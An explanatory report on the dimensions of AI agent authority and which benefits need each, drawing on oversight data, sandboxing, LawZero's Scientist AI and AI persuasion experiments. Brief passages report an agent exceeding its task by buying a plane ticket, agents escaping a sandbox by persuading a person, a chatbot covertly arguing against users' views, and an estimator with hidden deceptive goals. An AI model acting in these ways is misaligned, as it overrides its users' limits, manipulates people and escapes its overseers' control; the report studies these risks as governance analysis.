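# The dimensions of AI authority and which benefits require each

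## What is AI authority, and what are its four dimensions?

The authority of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it may do, and has the means to do, without asking anyone for further approval. A chatbot that only answers questions has very little authority, while a program that reads a company's email, pays its suppliers and reports once a month has a good deal, even if the same model runs both. Authority became a practical matter with the spread of AI agents, because whoever sets up an agent must decide how much it may do alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

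Deciding how much authority to give an AI system involves at least four choices: how wide a range of actions it may take, how long it works before a person checks, how much money and other resources it controls, and whether anyone can undo what it does. People often discuss these as a single choice between more autonomy and less. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Any one of four limits would have prevented all or most of the loss: no access to airline websites, a review of the agent's purchases that evening, a fifty-dollar spending limit, or a rule that it may buy only what it can return. These limits reduce the agent's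 usefulness by different amounts. The baker doesn't need the agent to reach airline websites, but a rule allowing only returnable purchases would rule out the cake, because few shops take back cream.

### Authority, capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system is able to do, and it can far exceed the system's authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could write a valid order to a stockbroker but whose permissions forbid it to place one. In that paper's scheme, the person or body the agent works for declares a ceiling, and the agent's authority at any moment lies within it. A more capable model or a broader job description does not raise the ceiling. A prompt that assigns the agent a role may well steer its behaviour, but it is not an enforceable limit.

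Under this definition, authority requires both permission and means. Anthropic describes an agent as four layers: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which it all runs. Without tools, a model can read a receipt from a business trip but cannot file the expense claim, so permission to file it would have no effect. An agent with a stored payment card and an instruction never to use it has the means to spend but not the permission. It therefore lacks the authority to spend, but only its compliance with the instruction prevents it from doing so.

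Autonomy is easily confused with authority, but authority also includes what an agent is able to do while the user is away. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a decision for the developer, separate from capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action therefore has low autonomy, and it also has little authority. The paper also describes an agent that runs all day in the background unwatched but can only call a calculator. This agent has high autonomy but little authority, because there is almost nothing it can do.

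Authority comes in degrees. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that engineers write an AI system's authority into its requirements as a series of tiers, together with the oversight that applies and how control returns to a person. Its examples are an agent that coordinates hospital discharges and another that reviews code.

### The four dimensions and their units

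Breadth is the range of different actions, tools and systems available to the AI. The natural measure is the number of tools and systems it can use, but this is rough because a command line counts as one tool yet allows thousands of actions, while a second search engine adds almost nothing. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, address this by counting a new tool or data source only if it widens what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. They include data sources because, they argue, access to data constrains an agent as much as the list of actions it may take.

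Unsupervised duration is the time, in minutes or hours, that an AI works between points at which a person sees what it is doing and could stop it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts work until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds in the months up to February 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes by early January. Turn length is an upper bound on unsupervised duration, since a user watching the screen could have stepped in at any moment. A better-known figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a human nearly five hours. That figure measures capability by the difficulty of the work, and the model's own running time may be much shorter. A faster model also gets more done between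 checks, so for very fast systems the number of actions between checks may be a better measure than minutes.

Resource control covers the money, computing power, equipment and staff time that an AI may commit on its own decision, measured in dollars or hours. An AI has this control only when it decides whether to spend, how much, or on what. If a person specified and fully budgeted a job, that person made the commitment, even if the agent runs up a large bill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists a task's cost (model usage, fees, energy) and its resource requirements as separate items, apart from its duration and reversibility. Staff time is included because authority can extend over people. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines authority to include what an agent can require of others.

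The last dimension, irreversibility, is measured by how difficult it is to undo an action's effects, if they can be undone at all. Tomašev and colleagues count a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a draft email or a flag on a database entry as reversible. Safin and Balta offer a finer scale, on which actions become harder to undo as the system's reach grows. The scale starts with reasoning over text that the user supplies, followed by using tools in a contained environment and read-only access to outside sources. The next level is changes that are easy to reverse, such as a pending case note, and the highest is payments and formal filings, which may need a cancellation or an appeal to reverse. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so a mistaken payment is as hard to recover when a manager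 approved it as when software made it alone.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by its customers' agents. Claude classified the calls, and the company could not always tell a real trade from a simulated one. The share of calls that are irreversible is also a poor guide to their importance. If an agent edits a document two hundred times and then publishes it, only one of its 201 steps is irreversible, but publishing is the step that has consequences.

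A system's levels on the four dimensions, listed side by side, are its authority profile.

### Supervision and the sealed workspace

Unsupervised duration depends on what counts as supervision. A system may have to wait for approval before each action, or it may carry on while a person watches and can interrupt. Anthropic found that Claude Code users move from approving towards watching as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions; by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in the method of oversight rather than a loss of it. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some new users may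 have approved actions manually only because they had not yet found the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work, which needs more correction.

Requiring approval before every step removes nearly all of an AI system's authority, because the system may do nothing without permission. Monitoring shortens only the time the system acts unsupervised, and leaves its range of actions and its budget unchanged. Monitoring works only when the person watching can react before the damage is complete, so it is a decent safeguard for an hour of editing but a poor one for a wire transfer.

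Many arrangements lie in between. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before work begins. One approval may cover dozens of steps, so it in effect grants the agent authority for the length of the plan. Shavit and colleagues suggest a time-out, after which an agent halts until a human reauthorises it. Reading a log the next day does not count as supervision in this sense, because the reader can no longer stop the actions it records. Shavit and colleagues conclude that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

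Where an AI acts matters as much as who is watching it. A sealed workspace, which programmers usually call a sandbox, is a computing environment in which an AI can act freely but can't affect anything outside. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, describes two separate controls. The sandbox setting determines whether the agent can only read files, can edit files and run routine commands within a project folder, or can use the whole machine. The approval setting determines whether the agent must ask before running any command that is not on a trusted list, only when it needs to go beyond what the sandbox allows, or never. If a user limits the agent to the project folder and has it ask only before going outside, it can work for long stretches without interruption, because routine steps stay within the folder.

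Work in a sealed workspace differs from work on the outside world mainly in its low irreversibility. If an agent ruins a copy of a database, someone can restore the copy. A system can therefore have great breadth and run for days in the workspace while doing almost nothing that a reset couldn't undo. The exception is the computing time it uses, which can't be recovered.

Seals are also imperfect. The project folder in Codex holds the user's actual files, and a result is useful only once it leaves the workspace. Shavit and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an agent forbidden to do something might email a person and persuade them to do it, and that the sandboxes of the time might not contain highly capable agents. An agent that gets out this way has exceeded its authority without being granted any more.

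### Other ways of dividing the subject

Several published schemes divide the same subject differently, and they start from different ideas of what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term still lacks a standard definition. Their own survey uses five dimensions, including learning and the ability to keep memory and intent consistent over time. The four dimensions of authority leave out much of what these schemes cover, because they describe what somebody lets the system do, while most of the schemes describe the system itself.

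Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 3 for generality and 2 for efficacy. Generality differs from breadth of authority. ChatGPT-3.5 could give advice, translate and write code, but it could not act online, so its breadth was close to nil. Generality and goal complexity are measures of capability, which the four dimensions of authority omit by design. This omission is a limitation, because even a generous grant of authority brings no benefit if the system cannot handle a goal with many interlocking parts.

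Efficacy also includes how much the setting matters to human life and how much a system influences the world through people. The setting matters because a mistake in traffic is far more serious than one in a simulated game. As for influence through people, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit a chatbot with some effect on the world because its answers shape what readers think and decide, although it has almost no authority. For studying benefits, though, efficacy combines too many things. A tightly constrained agent in the physical world and a moderately powerful one that acts only through people are both rated level 3, even though different limits would hamper each.

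Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools and the request constant and vary only the user's role. Their agent has to report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user who is the operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point. A consultant gives direction when the agent asks for it, an approver clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions, and an observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. These levels describe what the person contributes, which unsupervised duration does not measure. Two agents might both pause every half hour, one to ask which line of research looks promising and the other to get a password. The levels do not measure what the agent could spend or destroy in that half hour.

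The scheme that differs most from the four dimensions comes from LawZero, an organisation that works on safe AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a capacity to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence, and they argue that removing any one of them substantially lowers the risk. Affordances correspond roughly to breadth and intelligence to capability, but goal-directedness has no counterpart among the four dimensions. This is a serious gap for anyone concerned about danger, because the risk of giving a system a budget depends on what it would tend to do with the money. LawZero's proposed Scientist AI relies on keeping goal-directedness out.

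*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, gives a breakdown closer to authority. It identifies three root causes of the damage a malfunctioning language model can do: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality and permissions both fall mostly under breadth, and there is no separate category for spending or for how hard an action is to undo.

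The four dimensions are useful for studying benefits because an operator can change each one without changing the model. The operator can remove a tool, check more often, lower a spending limit, or send final submissions to a person. Whether these settings are independent is debatable, and Safin and Balta hold that reach and autonomy constrain each other.

### Capping one dimension at a time

A cap limits one dimension and leaves the others unchanged. We can test whether a benefit depends on a dimension by taking a system that delivers the benefit and capping that dimension at a low level. If most of the benefit disappears, it requires that dimension. If the benefit survives but comes later or costs more, the dimension is helpful. If the benefit is unchanged, the dimension is irrelevant. A calendar assistant and an ordinary thermostat illustrate the test and show how much the results can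 differ between two modest systems.

| Dimension | Unit | Calendar assistant | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Tools and systems within reach | Calendar, contacts, email | One switch |
| Unsupervised duration | Time between checks | Hours | Weeks |
| Resource control | Money, computing or staff hours committed | Some of colleagues' time, no money | Heating fuel |
| Irreversibility | Cost of undoing | An apology and a new invitation | A few hours of cooling |

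The assistant's benefit is that it arranges meetings without the owner having to write the messages. This requires breadth, because an assistant that can only read the calendar can suggest a free hour but leaves the owner to write to everyone. If the assistant has email access but its duration is capped, it must stop for approval more often. Anthropic gives an example of this setting: in its Claude apps, a user can always allow the assistant to read the calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Each approval takes a few seconds, and a reply that arrives at midnight waits until morning, so longer unsupervised work is helpful but not required. If irreversibility is capped so that the assistant can make only tentative bookings, which lapse unless the owner confirms them, the owner has one small extra chore a day. A budget of zero changes nothing. The effect of capping staff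 time is less clear. If colleagues can decline, the assistant is only requesting their hours, but in an office where it writes straight into their calendars, a one-hour meeting of ten people commits ten working hours, and a cap would make a noticeable difference.

The thermostat gives nearly the opposite result. Its benefit is a steady temperature with nobody attending to it. Breadth is irrelevant because the thermostat needs only one action, and irreversibility is irrelevant because an overheated room cools by itself. But if a person must check it every ten minutes, the whole benefit is lost, because that person might as well work the switch. Capping its fuel at a normal day's consumption makes no difference, while capping it at zero leaves the house cold, so calling fuel "required" means little without giving the level of the cap.

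Whether a benefit requires a given dimension of authority also depends on how one describes the benefit. If the benefit is "meetings arranged", a human secretary can do whatever a cap on the AI's authority prevents it from doing, so every dimension is at most helpful. If it is "meetings arranged without my attention", each approval the user has to give directly reduces the benefit.

Applying one cap at a time can also miss substitutes. Suppose the assistant does have a small budget and can find a room either through the office booking system or by paying for one down the street. It can still get a room if it loses either the booking system or the money, but not if it loses both.

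## Which benefits need only answers and advice?

Many of the benefits people expect from AI come from information, such as a mathematical proof, the shape of a protein, the path of a storm or the location of a security flaw in a company's code. The AI system supplies the answer, and people publish the proof, design the experiment, order the evacuation or write the patch. Because people take those actions, the system can provide most of the benefit with very little authority outside its own workspace.

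Finding the answer can still take a lot of time and computing power. A program that searches for security flaws has to read source code and usually has to run it, but it can do both with a copy of the software on an isolated machine.

### A proof from a sealed workspace

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

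On September 1, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems. The agents worked in groups whose members could message each other, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier question, about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verifying it.

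The agents needed little breadth, because a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code were enough. But they had to work without approval for each step. They sent 2.7 million messages on this problem, more than eight a second, so nobody could have read them all as they appeared. OpenAI monitored the agents and staff redirected them during the run, so 88 hours is an upper bound on how long they worked unsupervised.

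OpenAI's executives put the computing cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. But the agents controlled only a little of this spending. Staff chose the problems and decided how many agents to put on each, while the agents chose which approaches to pursue with their share. The only irreversible thing the agents did was use up computing time, and the benefit left the workspace as text.

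Anyone who doubts the result can run the Lean version, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps before it. A mathematician still has to read the statement that Lean has checked, but this takes far less work than reading the proof. In OpenAI's proof, for example, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference to whether a flow blows up.

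Lean cannot settle who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already proved a blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that traced back to them. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved that result first and denies that its researchers or agents saw their unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. For scientists who worry about this, the problem lies with the company that runs the agents, and limiting the agents' authority would not solve it.

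### Hurricane forecasts and track records

Forecasters can decide how far to trust a new hurricane forecast by comparing many earlier forecasts with where the storms went. Nobody can check the new forecast itself before the storm arrives, and by then it is too late to evacuate.

Google DeepMind's cyclone model built such a record quickly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Developers choose how to run tests on past storms, so results from live seasons are more convincing. In its verification of the 2025 season, the National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US forecasts, found that its own forecasts of storms' paths beat most models, though DeepMind's was slightly better at short range. In 2026, through September 6, the DeepMind model's path forecasts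 beat the official ones by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), and its forecasts of storm strength were as good as the official ones. A month later, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

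The model needs almost no authority to provide this benefit. It produces a 15-day weather forecast in under a minute on one of Google's chips. Google DeepMind refers the public to national weather agencies for official warnings.

Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, suggests a reason to doubt that the public would gain if the model issued warnings itself. DeepMind's model had the smallest average error on Lowell's path, but its forecasts jumped around from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that it had found the right path sooner. Forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for this steadiness because an evacuation is hard to start, cancel and start again. But if the model is 30 percent more accurate five days ahead, people who smooth its output may also be discarding useful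 information. One storm isn't enough to show which effect is larger.

A track record is evidence only about what was measured. In 2025 the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths well, but WPLG Local 10 reports that its forecasts of their strength were worse than historical averages. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut those errors to a third in tests on the previous season. Rare events are a harder problem. ECOticias describes an experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, in which a weather model trained without strong hurricanes could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. A good record on ordinary storms is therefore weaker evidence about the storms that do the most damage.

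### Why cheap checking matters

If an answer is easy to check, the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced it. OpenAI's agents could have written a thousand wrong proofs along the way without harming anyone, as long as Lean rejected them. A report of a security flaw can also be easy to check if it includes an input that crashes the program, because the maintainer can run it. Without such an input, an engineer might need a day to investigate each report, and if nine reports in ten are false alarms, finding each real flaw would take ten days of work on average. A predicted protein structure is usually harder to check, because a laboratory has to determine the real structure by experiment. Researchers can reserve those experiments for the few proteins they care most about.

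Even in these fields, some answers are hard to check. A maintainer can confirm that a reported flaw exists but can't easily confirm that an AI has found every flaw, so the answer "this program is safe" is much harder to use than "this program fails here".

Advice is hardest to check when it concerns a large, one-off decision. If an AI advises a government to sign a treaty or a company to buy its rival, the results may take years to appear, and nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise. There are also too few similar cases to build a track record. People who take such advice have to rely on the AI's honesty or on their own ability to judge its arguments.

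### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, and LawZero, the organisation he co-leads, want to build an AI that people could trust to be honest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system that understands the world without pursuing goals in it can provide many of AI's benefits. The paper proposes three uses for such a system: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

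The proposed Scientist AI has two main parts, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the generator and the estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses, explanations and chains of reasoning. The estimator gives the probability that a statement is true. The generator can be allowed to produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator evaluates them before they have any effect. Only the estimator has to be neutral, and LawZero tries to ensure this through the training data and process.

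The data must separate facts from claims. A conventional language model learns from sentences such as "the Sun revolves around the Earth". LawZero would rewrite this sentence to say that Ptolemy wrote it, which is true. The estimator would then have to work out whether Ptolemy was right. LawZero wants the system to learn from what people have written without imitating their errors or their goals.

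The training process must also ignore the consequences of the system's answers, a property that LawZero calls consequence invariance. If a developer rewarded a hurricane model whenever people evacuated, the model might learn to exaggerate, because frightening forecasts get people to leave. With consequence invariance, training scores an answer only by how well it fits a fixed set of data. The system can still predict the effects of an action, including publishing its own forecast, but training does not reward it for causing one outcome rather than another.

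Fornasiere and colleagues state that the Scientist AI does not perform experiments or seek knowledge beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all the existing observations equally well, it averages their predictions and does not try to find out which theory is right. Bengio and Cohen's paper argues that researchers can still use such predictions to design experiments. A researcher could ask the AI what each theory predicts for several possible experiments, then run the one where the predictions differ most. The AI would need no laboratory equipment, but research would move only as fast as people or other machines could do the experiments, which is a serious limit in drug discovery.

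OpenAI's proof came from agents that pursued a goal for days, and the company relied on isolation and monitoring to keep them from affecting anything else. LawZero, by contrast, wants to remove an AI's goals as well as restrict its actions. Isolation may be enough for a proof that Lean can check, but the case for a system without goals is stronger when the user can't check the answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator by accident. They consider serious harms that an estimator could cause only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, across many questions or by a very large margin. They then group all possible estimators into bands according to how well they meet the training objective. Their theorem states that

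probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if at most one estimator in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is no more than one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because coordinated deception is a rare pattern, and that C is small because training never rewards an estimator for its effects on the world.

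The theorem depends on those two arguments, which LawZero proposes to test by experiment. It also covers only one danger, an estimator with hidden goals of its own. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through adversarial questions, or the safety of agents built on the estimator. An honest estimator might still miss a hazard because its data contained too little about it. The paper gives requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) sensibly concludes that such a system could supply more trustworthy predictions, but that users would still need independent verification and operational controls.

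### Is advice itself a form of power?

An adviser with no formal authority may still determine what happens if the person in charge always follows the advice. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A subordinate who knows more than the boss can have real authority while the boss keeps formal authority.

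In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. She accepts, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

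E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own investigation.

Suppose the boss is busy, so that E is 0.1, and the subordinate is diligent, so that e is 0.9. The subordinate then makes the choice 81 percent of the time, although the boss always has the right to overrule him. She approves his proposals because that is her best option whenever she lacks information of her own. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's real authority. An AI that produces advice faster than anyone can read it creates the same conditions.

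In Aghion and Tirole's model, information is "hard" if the other party can verify it instantly and without effort. A Lean proof comes close to this, while most policy advice is "soft". Because the boss can check hard information, it protects her from a bad project that the subordinate presents as a good one. But the subordinate chooses which projects to report, so the boss may never hear of one that would have suited her better. The subordinate in the model has his own interests, whereas LawZero hopes its estimator would have none. If LawZero succeeded, advice approved without checking could still be mistaken, but it would not be slanted to serve any interests of the estimator's own.

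The model does not measure how often people approve an AI's proposals without reading them. Claude Code users provide some evidence, since with experience they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. Such approval is avoidable. Forecasters at the hurricane center, for example, have other models and long experience to draw on, so they can depart from DeepMind's forecast when they see a reason to.

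### What the persuasion experiments found

An adviser could also gain power by changing what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

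The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. More worryingly for anyone relying on advice, participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's influence had dropped from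 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants were in paid studies and had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined ordinary use instead in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

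The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. When people were simply asked whether they supported a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, 40 percent of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This didn't fully explain the small effect, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

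This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change many people's political views by slipping remarks into everyday chats, at least with an instruction as restrained as this one. It is less reassuring about AI advisers, because a minister who asks for a briefing on basic income has chosen the subject and will read the whole answer, which is much closer to the open conversation. However, the minister can consult colleagues, newspapers and opponents afterwards, whereas the survey participants heard only one side.

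### Rival advisers, checkable answers and narrow questions

People can limit an adviser's real authority without giving up the advice, for example by consulting several advisers. If two AI systems give conflicting recommendations, even a boss who knew nothing about the projects learns there is something to investigate. This works only if the advisers are independent, and systems from one company may share the same errors. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides of a contest have equally good AI, the companies that supply it can decide which positions their models will argue for. Their findings also suggest keeping the advisers' submissions short, since otherwise the longer list of claims may win regardless of its accuracy.

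People may not need to trust an AI if they can check its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to a long tradition in computer science that pairs a powerful but untrusted "prover" with a limited but trustworthy "verifier". An official can do the same by asking an AI for evidence that a junior analyst could confirm in an afternoon, and disregarding whatever the analyst can't confirm. Outsiders can check the AI too. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its answers.

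The third safeguard is to ask narrow questions. An AI that may answer only with a probability has far less room to persuade than one that writes 294 words at a time, and LawZero plans to restrict the Scientist AI's public users to factual queries. Forecasts can still change events, since a published prediction that a bank will fail may cause the run that ruins it. Narrow questions also work best for people who already understand their problem, such as hurricane forecasters. A new minister may need advice because she doesn't yet know which questions matter.

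## Which benefits need a wide range of actions?

If an AI only recommends a flight, someone still has to enter the passport number, pay, and tell the hotel when to expect the guest. An AI that can use the traveller's mail, calendar and bank account can do these tasks too, but it needs the authority to take a wide range of actions.

One system may not need to hold all this access. A household could use one assistant for mail, another for the calendar and a third for bills. The household would then have broad AI help, even though each assistant had narrow access.

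### What many tools add

In personal assistance, much of the benefit comes from using tools together. Handling an electricity bill, for example, can mean reading an email, adding the due date to a calendar and making a payment. If a separate assistant handles each tool, a person has to copy the amount and the date from one to the next, which is most of the chore. A programmer could write a short program to connect each pair of tools, which would take only three programs for three tools. But ten tools make 45 pairs, and many chores use three or four tools in an order that nobody planned, so a single system with access to all ten is easier.

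Office work involves even more programs. APEX-Agents tests AI on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives it 79 tools and a file system cluttered with duplicates and unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the top score was 30 percent in February 2026. They suspect that the tools held the models back, because many only wrap well-known Python libraries that a model could probably use better directly. A model with little more than a coding environment might have scored higher. Giving an agent more tools may therefore make it perform worse.

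Permission to read and permission to change things bring different benefits. Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The agent needs to read very widely, but it never alters an official record.

No fixed list of actions covers problems that nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent is writing a sales report and finds last year's figures in an obsolete file format. It can write a converter if it's able to run code, but it has to stop if it can only open spreadsheets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that the value of agents lies in flexible execution, and that this tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. But the agent can write its converter in a sealed workspace. Only some unforeseen problems, such as a supplier no longer taking orders by email, require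 a new way to reach the outside world.

### One general agent or many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Developers could instead build a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translating a book counts as a service, even if it requires knowing a great deal of history and engineering. Drexler thought such services could automate human tasks gradually and perhaps completely. The services could include AI research itself, so existing services could help build new ones for new kinds of tasks.

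Single models have learned to do many kinds of work since 2019, when it was natural to picture a separately trained model behind each service. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 percent of them. This weakens the case for narrow models but not for narrow permissions. A company can run one model as five services and give each only the accounts it needs.

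The writer Gwern argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that people want results, and advice is only a substitute for them. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination without driving. He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next learns more from the same effort. For example, researchers who check a clinical trial's results as they arrive can often stop it after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

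Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. He adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting. This matters because extra options help only an agent that chooses well among them.

The two arguments support different ranges of action. Choosing data, running code and allocating computing time can all happen in a sealed workspace, as they did when OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. The argument from intelligence therefore mostly supports freedom inside the workspace. The economic argument supports access to the outside world, but a collection of services could provide that too. Drexler's approach works least well for open-ended requests, such as "run my shop and make money", because nobody can say in advance which services the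 job will need.

Gwern's own examples also suggest that the first few options may matter most. If customers join queues at random, some queues grow long. If each customer checks two queues and joins the shorter, the longest expected delay falls sharply, and checking additional queues adds much less benefit. Tools may not behave like queues, but an agent may likewise gain more from a second way to do a job than from a tenth.

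A designer can also divide an agent's goals, understanding of its situation, planning and means of acting among different systems or people. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plan and then carries it out supplies everything except the planning. A company could similarly let a very capable model write plans without access to company accounts, while a simple program with access carries out only the kinds of step it recognises. The model would have little breadth, although the whole arrangement could have a lot. The weak point is the connection between the parts, because the planner must learn enough about the situation to plan well, and the simple program won't carry out any unusual step.

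Dividing the work among several agents can introduce new failures that emerge from the way the agents interact (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). A company that runs all its own services can still inspect and change the whole system, but no single company can do so if the services belong to several companies.

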